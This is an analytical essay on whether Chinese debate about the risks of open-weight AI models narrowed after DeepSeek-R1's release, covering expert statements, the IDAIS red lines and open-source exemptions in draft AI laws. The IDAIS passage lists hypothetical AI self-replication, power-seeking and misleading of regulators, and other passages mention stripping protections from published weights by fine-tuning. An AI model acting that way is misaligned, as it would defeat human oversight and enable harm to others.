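# DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese debate over the risks of open-weight models

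## What was released, and how a narrower debate could be recognised

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, a start-up in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This helps most in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model writes. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore run R1 and change it. In China the release became a source of national pride. Did that make it harder to argue in public there that releasing weights can be dangerous?

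### The model and its weights

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general model with 671 billion weights that it had released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The researchers gave the model problems with checkable answers, had it write 16 answers to each, and scored every answer by a fixed rule, such as whether the code passed its tests. They then adjusted the weights to make answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely. They showed the model no examples of how to reason, yet its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first version wrote badly and mixed Chinese with English, so for R1 itself the researchers added examples of readable reasoning and, towards the end, rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

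DeepSeek (2025) claimed in its release note that R1 performed on a par with o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released the previous September. DeepSeek gave a training cost of under $6 million, though Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) point out in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* that this figure almost certainly leaves out the data centres, the purchase of the chips and the salaries. Investors reacted a week later, on Monday 27 January, when shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17% and the company lost roughly $600 billion in market value (Fortune, 2025). Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that this was the largest one-day loss by any company in the history of the American stock market.

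DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", but strictly speaking it is an open-weight model. Many developers reserve "open source" for systems whose makers also publish the training data and code, and DeepSeek did not publish the data. The OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry records little more than the size of the collection, 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in Chinese and English. The Chinese term *kaiyuan*, "open source", usually covers both open-weight and open-source models. In the English text of the press release that Geopolitechs published, DeepSeek speaks of "open-sourcing the model weights". V3's licence had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, but DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets people use, modify and redistribute the model with almost no restrictions.

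Once people have copied the weights to their own machines, the developer can neither take them back nor see what happens to them. Anyone with a copy can also remove the model's protections by training it further, a weakness that Guo and colleagues acknowledge for any public model. Critics mainly worry about misuse risk, the risk that somebody uses such a model for cyberattacks or to make a biological or chemical weapon. The size of that risk depends on more than the model. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and that an attacker still needs expertise.

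### Where the argument takes place

Much of the Chinese debate over AI rules takes place outside the ministries that write them, and before they do so. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a "world of ideas" in which think-tank scholars, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists put forward and criticise proposals. The institutions he singles out include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University. Scholars also publish in journals and speak at conferences, above all at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai. Commercial news sites and public accounts on the messaging app WeChat carry essays and interviews for a wider readership.

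Editors of Party newspapers use space and repetition to show what the leadership cares about. China Media Project (2025) gives the example of a *People's Daily* front page in August 2025 on Xi Jinping's visit to Tibet, with headline after headline beginning with Xi's name. If such a paper carries no warnings about open weights, that is much better evidence of the leadership's message than of what Chinese engineers or lawyers think.

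In Sheehan's account, how freely people can argue about a subject depends on how politically charged it is. There is almost no room to debate Taiwan. He found relatively more room to debate AI regulation in 2023, perhaps because the questions were technical and new. That spring the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued a very strict draft rule on generative AI. Scholars criticised it at roundtables and in articles, companies lobbied against it, and the final text in July adopted many of their suggestions (Singer and Sheehan, 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*). This is a good example of open debate, but those critics wanted looser rules at a time when the government badly wanted growth. Someone who asks for tighter rules on a national champion is in a different position.

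Sheehan's account also gives the best reason to expect a narrower debate after R1. If people have less room to speak as a subject gains political weight, and R1 gave open release a great deal of it, then critics of open release should have had less room from January 2025 on. This is a prediction, and the general evidence on Chinese censorship cannot confirm it. RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI* calls China the world's biggest prison for journalists, and the New York Times reported in October 2025 on the punishment of social media users for being "excessively pessimistic", but neither is evidence about open weights. Some alarm about AI is also plainly allowed. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds fears of mass unemployment reflected in state media, even though the party has begun to worry about how anxious the public is.

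An outsider can infer little from silence alone. A scholar who writes nothing about the dangers of open weights may never have seen any, may have changed their mind, may be holding back, may have had an article rejected, or may have made the case in private. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, for example, discussed AI safety with Chinese officials in private meetings around WAIC in 2025, according to the *Special Edition* newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and reports in English on Chinese writing about it.

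A word search will wrongly count many Chinese sentences as warnings about open weights, because key terms have more than one meaning. The word *anquan* means both safety and security. A translator may have to write "safety/security", as ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* does, because the original leaves the choice open. An official who warns of the *anquan* risks of open models could mean that criminals will misuse them, that they will produce politically forbidden text, or that Chinese firms depend on foreign code. Context sometimes settles which is meant. In July 2024 the party leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in a passage on public safety, which an expert interviewed by the China Media Project took as a sign that the concern went beyond content control. AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean that a system acts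 against human intent and cannot be stopped, but Chinese officials also use the phrase more broadly.

### Four signs of narrowing

In this comparison, a cautionary voice is a public statement that releasing weights carries risks which call for limits, tests or delay. General worry about AI does not count. The debate narrows if such voices become fewer, weaker or less visible, or if speaking up has worse consequences for the speaker. Each of these changes would leave different evidence.

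| Sign | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cautionary statements | People who warned about open weights in 2024 drop the subject, and nobody replaces them | The same people, or new ones, go on asking for limits, tests or delay |
| Weaker statements | Authors who once asked for tests before release now merely mention that risks exist; drafters delete a clause on open models | Demands stay as specific as before, or gain detail, such as a named danger that should stop a release |
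| Less public venues | Warnings move from newspapers and open sessions to closed meetings, or appear only in English | Warnings appear in official documents, on the main stage at WAIC or in the party press |
| Penalties for speaking | Censors delete an article, an employer disciplines its author, or online crowds attack the author as unpatriotic | Critics keep their posts and officials continue to ask for their advice |

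The first sign looks the easiest to measure, but the number of cautionary voices can mislead without their share of the debate, because R1 caused far more people to talk about open models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 articles on the subject called for caution in 2024, and 20 of 1,000 in 2025. The number of cautionary voices would have doubled while their share dropped from 10% to 2%. That is not a fall in number by the definition above, but visibility may well have fallen, since a reader in 2025 would have come across caution much less often.

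Strength is a matter of judgement, and some texts are borderline. Guo and colleagues, writing for DeepSeek itself, state explicitly that further training can compromise a public model's protections. They rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, and higher when a separate risk control system works alongside it. But they do not conclude that anyone should limit or delay the release of weights, so they acknowledge the risk without qualifying as a cautionary voice. Safety tests can be just as hard to classify. In February 2025 Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, gave Chinese models multiple-choice questions on recognising risky content. R1 got 71% right and V3, the older model, 84%. A critic of open release could cite that result, but reporting it does not amount to calling for restraint.

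A change in where warnings are published may or may not mean that the debate has narrowed. It would be odd to count a warning as silenced if it disappears from newspapers but appears in a national technical standard, where fewer people will read it but those who do may have to comply with it.

Penalties for speaking would be the strongest sign of a narrower debate, but also the one most likely to stay hidden, because people who censor themselves are never penalised. Other forms of pressure can also be mistaken for such penalties. Singer and Sheehan relay reports that some DeepSeek employees had to surrender their passports and that provincial officials screened investors who wanted to meet the company's leaders. These are serious controls, but the passports were reportedly taken because the employees had access to information that might count as state secrets, and nothing in the reports connects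 either measure to anyone's views on open release.

### Other explanations for a quiet debate

Even a clear drop in caution after January 2025 would not prove that the celebration of R1 caused it. An absence of caution would be weaker evidence still, because hardly anyone may have been arguing against open weights in 2024 either. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found concern about AI safety rising in Beijing five months before R1, though still tied to technological competition. That concern was about AI in general, so it does not show that people were worried about open weights.

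People may also have been persuaded. Several Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI systems produce an extraordinary danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first, because the best Chinese open models trail the leading American ones by roughly six months. Officials would then have time to stop the next release. People can dispute this argument, since six months is not long and models already released stay released, but they can also hold it sincerely. Those who have been persuaded to support open release can normally explain why, and will say the same in private, whereas those under pressure are more likely to drop the subject without giving a reason. This test is imperfect because people under pressure also find reasons for their silence.

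Commercial interest is another possible explanation for the shift towards open models. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*, Chinese industry before R1 centred on closed models, and whether to "open or close" was debated. Hugging Face hosts open models and so has an interest in this account, but it fits the behaviour of the search company Baidu. Baidu's chief executive had been among the strongest Chinese advocates of closed models, and in June 2025 the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the shift partly to competitive pressure and the credibility that open release earns among researchers. Webster adds that companies short of chips struggle to serve many users themselves. If commerce explains the change, it should appear mainly among people with models to sell, and much less among law professors. It should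 also reverse when the business case does. In 2026 Alibaba kept the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 model closed, which Webster thinks was most likely a business decision, and then returned to releasing weights with Qwen 3.8.

A last complication is that several events in the months around R1's release made it more acceptable to talk about AI risk. Around the time of the release, sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments, and one of China's seven most senior officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). At the Paris summit in February, leading Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, then held its first session devoted to AI since 2018 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #20*). Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025)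 found that discussion of catastrophic risks in China became more concrete after R1. This is evidence against a general silencing, but criticism of open weights may still have shrunk while talk of AI risk grew.

Other events could have narrowed the debate. The trade war with the United States rallied the Chinese public in the first half of 2025, and could have made criticism of a Chinese success unwelcome whether or not the model's weights were open. Singer and Sheehan also suggest that AI companies, now under closer official attention, may hesitate more than before to depart from the party's implicit norms. This comes closer to the narrowing hypothesis than any other expert commentary, but it is a conjecture about companies and their safety policies, and they give no example of a company that kept quiet about open weights. Official enthusiasm for openness also predates R1. Webster traces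 the slogan "open source and openness" to the national AI plan of 2017.

### The missing count

The obvious way to tell whether the debate narrowed would be to count Chinese statements on open-weight risk before and after R1. English-language searches found no study that does this, though one may exist in Chinese. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) notes that researchers who analyse news about AI have, across the field as a whole, mostly mapped its themes and tone and seldom looked closely at risk, which may partly explain the gap. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, is a valuable running record, but its editors pick what seems important to people who work on AI safety, so a count of its items would measure their choices as well as the Chinese debate.

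A usable count would cover a fixed list of newspapers, journals and WeChat accounts over equal periods before and after 20 January 2025, and readers of Chinese would decide what each use of *anquan* refers to. It would also need copies of WeChat posts saved before anyone could delete the originals. Without such a count, the most informative evidence comes from people and institutions that addressed open weights both before and after the release, because at least the speaker is the same.

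## What Chinese experts said about open models in 2024

In late March 2024, ten months before R1, three influential figures in Chinese AI discussed open models in front of an audience in Beijing. The Intellectual, a non-profit whose WeChat account publishes discussions of science and its governance, hosted the event. The English text comes from *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, checked a machine translation only for obvious errors, so the exact wording may be unreliable.

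Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance. Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, one of the country's most advanced research institutes. Li Hang runs research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The moderator, Zhou Zhonghe, is an evolutionary biologist who edits The Intellectual and sits on the national political advisory body. Zhou raised the topic of open source through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and he most often steered the conversation back to safety.

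### Three answers on one stage

Xue wanted to encourage open source. He argued that today's AI research resembles basic science, where researchers normally publish their findings and earn credit for being first, and that companies can still compete on closed products. This is a good argument for publishing methods but a weaker one for publishing the weights of a finished model, because a model that people can use straight away looks more like a product than basic research. DeepSeek later did both with R1, describing how it had trained the model and giving away the weights.

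Zhou asked whether openness might itself be a safeguard. Xue acknowledged that some people feared extremists would misuse open models, but replied that anyone who intends evil "will always find a way", whether the technology is open or closed. He compared AI with biotechnology, which people can also misuse. He thought it mattered more to have a system for stopping those who try.

That reply fits the most capable and determined attackers, but other attackers matter too. The dispute is about marginal risk, which is how much harm open weights make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. No strong findings on marginal risk contradicted Xue. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) describes the evidence of it as quite limited for many kinds of harm. The evidence was better for AI-generated sexual images of children and of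 adults who had not consented, and that harm did stem from open models. The paper also notes that the image generators responsible need far less computing power than the largest models, so a licensing rule for the largest models would not have covered them.

The comparison with biotechnology supports Xue's argument less than he may have intended. Governments pursue people who misuse pathogens, but they also restrict who can obtain the most dangerous ones. Nobody can restrict access to model weights in this way once they are public, so the system Xue had in mind would have to catch people who misuse the models or guard the materials they need.

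Li Hang treated openness as a business decision. He agreed with a view he had heard from the computer scientist Harry Shum that the best company will never open its models, the second-best won't either if it hopes to catch up, and the third and fourth might, to gain an advantage. Zhou asked him to set commerce aside and consider technological development and safety. Li answered that Meta and others had opened their models for commercial benefit.

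Li's rule has described later events fairly well. DeepSeek was a challenger when it released R1, and Alibaba kept a flagship model closed in 2026, apparently for business reasons. Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?* instead presents open release as a public benefit that lowers costs and makes competition fairer for small firms. Both accounts can be true, since the same release can help small firms and the company itself. But Li's rule is hard to refute, because people can disagree about which company is third, and "might" covers whatever that company does. Only a clear leader giving away its best model would count against the rule.

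The rule would support the argument that new dangers will appear first in the leading American models, though Li did not draw that conclusion. It also implies that a Chinese company that took the lead would stop releasing weights even if regulators did not ask it to. Li gave no opinion on how dangerous open weights are, so if he says nothing on the subject after R1, that is not evidence that anyone has silenced him.

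Zhang Hongjiang agreed with Xue that openness helps while researchers are still exploring a field, because it lets them discuss and evaluate one another's work. When Zhou pressed him on the risks, he said that safety problems are inevitable in both open and closed models, but that open ones are easier to verify and review. He was the only panelist to make a concrete demand about the release of models, saying that in the future "any AI model released should pass safety certifications". He also wanted more money for safety research. He had heard at a closed-door meeting that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes into safety, and asked whether AI should spend 10% or 15%, given that it might lead to human extinction.

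Zhang's point about verification is partly right. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agree that public weights allow some forms of transparency, but add that documentation and training data would allow more. They also argue that nobody can interpret a model's test results correctly without knowing how the test questions relate to the training data. A model may have seen the answers during training. Without R1's training data, outsiders could examine the model but not rule this out.

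Timing is also a problem, because outsiders can inspect public weights only after release, when it is too late to withdraw them. Certification would have to come before release, when an open model has no advantage because a regulator can demand access to a closed one just as well. In Zhang's answer, therefore, openness helps people find faults, while certification is supposed to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public.

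China already had something similar for public services. Under rules from 2023, developers of chatbots and image generators offered to the public must register them, and regulators test each model before approving it. Concordia AI counted 238 such registrations in 2024. The tests deal mainly with political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Zhang may have meant more regulation of this kind, since *anquan* covers these concerns as well as larger dangers, but his remark about extinction suggests he also had the larger dangers in mind.

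He asked for tests before release, a demand that plainly covers open models. But he did not say that publishing weights creates a special danger, and he thought openness made the job easier. He is best counted as a borderline cautionary voice, though the most cautious of the three. Xue and Li both wanted government supervision, but they tied it to closed models. Xue argued that if companies keep their research closed for business reasons, regulators must make sure it stays within the law, and Li said much the same to an audience member who asked a question.

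### The same people had just signed the red lines

All three took the risks of AI seriously. Earlier in March they had taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists them as signatories of the statement from the Beijing meeting on 10 and 11 March, along with the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Li signed in a personal capacity, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). On the second day of the meeting, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, who received them enthusiastically, according to the organisers.

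In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories named five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could do any of these

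They put the burden of proof on developers. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

Publishing a model's weights is about the most complete way to distribute it, and a government can block this only beforehand. If the statement is read literally, then, Xue, Li and Zhang had endorsed a power to block the open release of a dangerous model a few weeks before they discussed open source on a panel. But the statement does not contain the words "open source", and none of them mentioned this power on the panel.

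The red line on weapons is awkward for Xue in particular. It makes sense only if a model could give people an ability they would otherwise lack, which contradicts his claim that they would always find a way. The likeliest explanation is that he thought current models fell well short of the line. It is consistent to favour open release today and limits above some threshold later. Someone with that view who thought R1 was still below the threshold could welcome it and say nothing about restrictions without having changed their mind or given in to pressure.

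Some of the signatories had been more explicit five months earlier. At the first dialogue, held in England in October 2023, they recommended mandatory registration for the creation, sale or use of models above a certain capability, "including open-source copies and derivatives". The full text is in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Four leading figures in Chinese AI signed: Zhang Hongjiang, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Chinese version has the same clause about open-source copies, so it was meant for Chinese readers too.

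This is the closest thing to a Chinese call for limits on open weights found from either year, though registration is not a ban and would be very hard to enforce on everyone who downloads and modifies a model. The signatories went further in another passage. They wanted developers of the most advanced models to show regulators, before deployment, that their systems would not cross red lines, and they wanted any system that crossed one shut down immediately, with all its copies. Nobody can shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so this demand implies opposing open release for any model that might cross a line, but the signatories did not say so.

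All four also signed the Beijing statement, which dropped the reference to open source and added a more general one to distribution. This change came ten months before R1. Had the reference disappeared between 2024 and 2025, it would have looked like good evidence of narrowing. But statements written by committee gain and lose clauses for many reasons, so a single change of this kind after the release would also deserve scepticism.

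The dialogues continued. Xue attended the meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, half a year after R1, where participants called for mandatory safety evaluations of advanced models and for monitoring before and after deployment. At least one member of the March panel thus continued to support tests for advanced AI, publicly and in China, although not specifically for open weights. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records a fifth meeting in London.

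### What experts said anonymously

People may hold back on stage, so anonymous interviews from the same months are a useful check. *How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks* (Xu and Castro, 2024) reports on interviews with 24 people from universities, research institutes, technology companies and consultancies, 19 of them from China and 5 from Britain. The researchers spoke to each person for about an hour between March and June 2024, let them choose whether to be recorded, removed their names, and sorted the answers by theme.

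All 24 interviewees thought that open models bring significant benefits. They mentioned closer inspection, collaboration, and access for independent developers who could never gather so much training data themselves. Their main worry about open models was malicious use, followed by privacy violations. But they agreed that people with bad intentions can attack or abuse both open and closed models. One Chinese interviewee said that to an attacker with the necessary knowledge, "whether the model is open or closed does not matter". A British interviewee said almost exactly what Xue had said in Beijing, that people who want to do bad things with AI will find a way regardless.

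The British answer suggests that the argument was common among people who work on AI, since Chinese politics would not explain why a British expert held it. The sample included only five Britons, however, so the comparison supports only limited conclusions.

Some interviewees wanted stricter rules. One in China thought developers should face consequences if they ignored safety protocols when releasing products, and another wanted legislators to set up a framework for assessing how powerful a model is at each stage of development. Some complained that open-source AI lacked standards for its use and management. Xu and Castro do not report anyone asking for weights to stay private. One Chinese interviewee praised a draft AI law by legal scholars because it would support open source with funding and tax deductions.

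The interviewees had little to fear from giving an unpopular answer, so the lack of opposition among them is stronger evidence than it would be at a public event. It suggests that no large group of Chinese experts privately opposed open release in 2024. But Xu and Castro chose their interviewees for their expertise, not at random, and apart from the unanimous answer on benefits, they don't report how many interviewees held each view on open models. The British Embassy in Beijing paid for the study, and the Center for Data Innovation, which published it, exists to promote data-driven innovation. Xu and Castro also describe the marginal risk of open models as often low, with more confidence than the evidence at the time justified.

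A warning can also be useless for the comparison because it is anonymous. The Center for Data Innovation published a statement from an international workshop in December 2024 whose participants urged researchers to study the marginal risks of open-source AI and ensure that those risks are reduced. The workshop's rules forbid naming the participants, so a Chinese reader in 2024 could not have known whether any of them were Chinese.

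### The promise that DeepSeek signed

On 24 December 2024, less than four weeks before R1's release, the AI Industry Alliance of China announced a set of safety commitments for companies. DeepSeek endorsed them, as did other start-ups such as Zhipu AI and MiniMax and large companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. Concordia AI puts the total at 17 companies. They promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously (including by having people attack them to find weaknesses), protect data and infrastructure, allow more outside oversight, and study the safety of AI agents.

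Under one clause, the companies were to adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", in Concordia AI's translation. DeepSeek therefore accepted in writing, just before releasing R1, that openness calls for some safety measures. But the word "appropriate" leaves the choice of measures to each company, and the clause names no danger that should stop a release. The terms were loose enough for Baidu to sign too, though its chief executive, Robin Li, was then arguing for closed models.

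Companies from several countries had made similar promises at the AI summit in Seoul that May, with more emphasis on defining thresholds for the gravest risks. Only three Chinese firms signed the Seoul promises. Both sets are voluntary, but CAICT, which works closely with the alliance, followed up on the Chinese one. It asked the 17 companies to describe their safety teams and the data they used for safety tests by 15 March 2025, almost two months after R1 came out, and referred them to the published safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Reports that spring still described the request as current.

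Concordia AI noted in its May 2024 report that DeepSeek's paper on an earlier model, V2, named alignment with human values as the ultimate objective but discussed no tests against any safety benchmark. The R1 paper covered safety, so DeepSeek published more about the risks of an open model after the commitments than before. It is unclear whether the commitments were the reason.

### The search for outright opposition

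In 2023 some Western researchers argued that developers should not publish the weights of certain highly capable models, at least at first, because the dangers might outweigh the benefits. Searches in English, and a shorter search in Chinese, found no Chinese expert who publicly took that position in 2023 or 2024. Some may well have done so in Chinese journals or on WeChat, but not prominently enough to appear in the main English-language records of the debate.

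Those records contain plenty of alarm about AI in general. Zeng Yi signed both an open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments and a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. In March 2024 he told an interviewer that a superintelligence "will see humans as humans see ants". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI. This American institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence and so has an interest in collecting such remarks, but Zeng's record clearly shows his concern. He was also one of the four who had signed the clause on registering open-source copies. His best-known warnings are about what AI may become rather than about open release, although one would expect someone with his record to oppose open release outright.

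Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi Jinping on AI in 2018, published two articles in late 2023 in newspapers run by the Central Party School and the party's publicity department. According to Concordia AI, he warned in them that general AI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". In June 2024 the chief executive of the start-up Baichuan compared general AI to nuclear bombs. That December a scholar at a think tank close to the security authorities argued against developing AI first and governing it later, and recommended preventing its misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, had already listed misuse and loss of control as risks in its safety framework.

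Fear of sounding alarmist can hardly explain, on its own, the lack of expert warnings about open weights before R1, since party newspapers were willing to print a warning about human extinction. Many experts probably did not think open release was the main problem.

Chinese speakers warned of misuse and loss of control in some detail at the safety forum that Concordia AI held at WAIC in July 2024, according to the organisers' summary (Concordia AI, 2024). Ya-Qin Zhang proposed rules that vary with the level of risk, ways to identify AI-generated content, a tenth of research effort for safety, clear red lines, and better international communication. The summary does not record him repeating the demand to register open-source copies. It was mainly foreign guests who discussed openness. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face argued that transparency helps safety by improving datasets and letting scientists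 check one another's work, and Gaël Varoquaux, from a French national research institute, described France's commitment to open source.

A few Chinese researchers treated a specific weakness of open weights, that users can strip out a model's protections through further training, as an engineering problem. Concordia AI found two studies from 2024 on preventing this malicious fine-tuning. If such methods worked reliably, developers could publish weights with much less risk, and bans would be unnecessary. Concordia AI had also co-authored a report, *Responsible Open-Sourcing of Foundation Models*, so people in Beijing were at least discussing the conditions under which developers should release weights.

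Concordia AI reported no opponents of open weights in its review of 2024. The part on expert opinion deliberately concentrated on people who had expressed concern about the risks of the most advanced AI, and said that others in China saw things differently. Those concerned people would be likely to include any opponents of open weights. The review could still have missed some, because it covered major conferences, international dialogues, state media and CAICT's reports, but not law journals or independent essays on WeChat.

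The same review shows that attention to safety was growing before R1. Fifteen of the 107 forums at WAIC dealt with AI safety and governance in 2024, compared with ten of 133 the year before. The baseline for judging what came after January 2025 is therefore a good deal of public concern about AI, general support for open models, and a few demands for registration or tests that would also apply to them. Hardly anyone wanted to keep weights private, so a fall in outright opposition would be almost impossible to detect. The milder demands are more useful to follow, as is the legal treatment of open source. In 2024, Chinese scholars were already proposing to exempt some open models from duties that closed ones would have to meet.

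## Open-source exemptions in the scholars' draft AI laws

China has no general law on AI. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and legal scholars soon began publishing drafts. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution with close ties to the government, lead work on the Model AI Law. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and six colleagues wrote the other main draft, known as the Scholars' Proposal. Neither draft has legal force. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Scholars' drafts can still influence legislation, because scholars had a large part in shaping China's personal information law.

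The scholars' drafts also allow a closer comparison than most of the evidence from 2024. The CASS group published versions before and after R1, so readers can see which clauses changed. Legal drafting is also more exact than a remark on a panel. Xue Lan could support openness in general terms, but anyone drafting an exemption has to decide which duties to lift and for whom.

### How the Model AI Law came to favour open source

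The first version, from August 2023, gave open models no special treatment. The English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), mentions open source only in a line encouraging universities, companies and others to build open-source platforms and communities. The draft relied mainly on a "negative list" of AI products and services that could seriously harm national security, the public or the economy. Anyone who wanted to develop or offer something on the list would first need a permit from a national AI office, while everything else would need only registration.

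An open-weight developer would have found some of the other duties very hard to meet. Developers of foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products, would have had to cut off anyone who seriously broke the law. If a problem arose during a product's development, the developer would have had to suspend or withdraw the product until it fixed the problem, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The drafters did not mention this conflict and may not have noticed it.

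The scholars introduced an exemption for open source in version 2.0, published in April 2024. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, quotes the article from version 3.0 and reports that only its number had changed since 2.0. Under this article, someone who gives away "certain code modules" needed for AI development, and clearly discloses what they do and what risks they carry, bears no legal liability. Someone who gives away a whole AI system may have their liability reduced or waived if they can show that they have a compliance system that meets national standards and have taken suitable safety measures.

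Published weights look more like an AI system than a code module, so a company such as DeepSeek could expect only the conditional relief. It would have to produce the evidence itself, and the word "may" leaves the decision to a court or regulator. The drafters set no upper limit on model size, but the relief covers only liability, which matters once something has gone wrong. *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (Akin Gump, 2024) notes that the drafters kept the permit system for the negative list in version 2.0, and none of the open-source clauses that Kazeeva quotes removes the permit requirement.

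The CASS group had turned towards open source nine months before R1, so the celebration of R1 cannot have persuaded the drafters to do so. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* mentions that an event co-hosted by Tsinghua's institute for AI governance had already included a roundtable in early 2024 on how an AI law should treat open models.

### The Scholars' Proposal

Zhang Linghan's group published its draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), in March 2024, a month before version 2.0 of the Model AI Law. Most of the group's members were law professors, but one was an engineer at CAICT. Their exemption went much further than the CASS group's. Under Article 95, the law would not apply at all to "free and open-source AI". The drafters attached no conditions to this exclusion, set no limit on a model's size and did not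 define open source.

The exclusion matters most for the largest models, because they would otherwise carry the heaviest duties. Zhang and colleagues classed a foundation model as "critical AI" if it exceeded certain thresholds for computing power, parameter count and scale of use. Its developer would need a security department and an emergency plan, and would have to assess risks at least once a year and report the results to regulators. Developers of general-purpose AI would also have to use "value alignment" and other techniques to make their systems safe. Read literally, Article 95 exempts even the most powerful open models from all these duties.

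Article 90 separately exempts open-source models from a liability rule. Under that rule, the provider of a foundation model shares liability for harm if it knows, or should know, that someone is using the model illegally and fails to act. The exemption looks redundant, because Article 95 already excludes free open-source models from the whole law. It may be meant to cover companies that charge for an open-source model, which Article 95 would not exclude. Or the drafters may not have checked one article against the other. Read literally, Article 95 would even prevent Article 19, on state support for open source, from applying to any free project.

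Article 95 also excludes personal use and scientific research, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of hobbyists and laboratories. But the wording would also cover a large company that gives away its best model. Such a company would have a reason to publish the weights, since this would free it from safety assessments that a closed competitor has to carry out. Kazeeva criticises the European Union's AI Act on related grounds, arguing that it exempts free and open-source systems without defining them precisely and so encourages companies to make systems that are merely "openish". However, Kazeeva finds the European exemption very limited in scope, whereas the exemption in Article 95 is total.

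Nothing in the draft shows that its drafters considered the danger of people misusing published weights, though they knew about the more dramatic warnings about AI. In January 2024 the AI Industry Alliance's policy and law working group, which Zhang Linghan co-chaired, held a seminar on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Zhang also told Global Times that the proposal could help prevent security risks. Article 41 does address a security problem in open source, by requiring developers to check the open-source software they build on for vulnerabilities.

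### One release under both drafts

Ng (2024) noted in an October talk, *AI Policy in China*, that both groups set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and listed exemptions for open source. However, the exemptions relate to the requirements very differently in the two drafts.

Suppose a Chinese company with a yearly turnover of 2 billion yuan, about $280 million, trains a very powerful general model and publishes the weights for free. A criminal then removes the model's protections and uses it to break into a hospital's computers.

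If the company had kept the model closed, the Scholars' Proposal would have required it to register within seven working days of hearing that regulators considered the model critical. It would also have needed the security department and the yearly assessments. After the attack, it would have had to compensate the hospital unless it could prove it was not at fault. For serious violations, regulators could have fined it up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover (100 million yuan).

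Under a literal reading of Article 95, the company has none of these duties because it published the weights for free. The hospital could sue the criminal but could not use this law against the company, even if the company knew about the misuse. Other Chinese laws would still apply, and so would this one if the company also sold access to the model through its own service. A strict regulator might argue that the duties applied until the day of release because the model was not yet open source during training, but the text does not settle this question.

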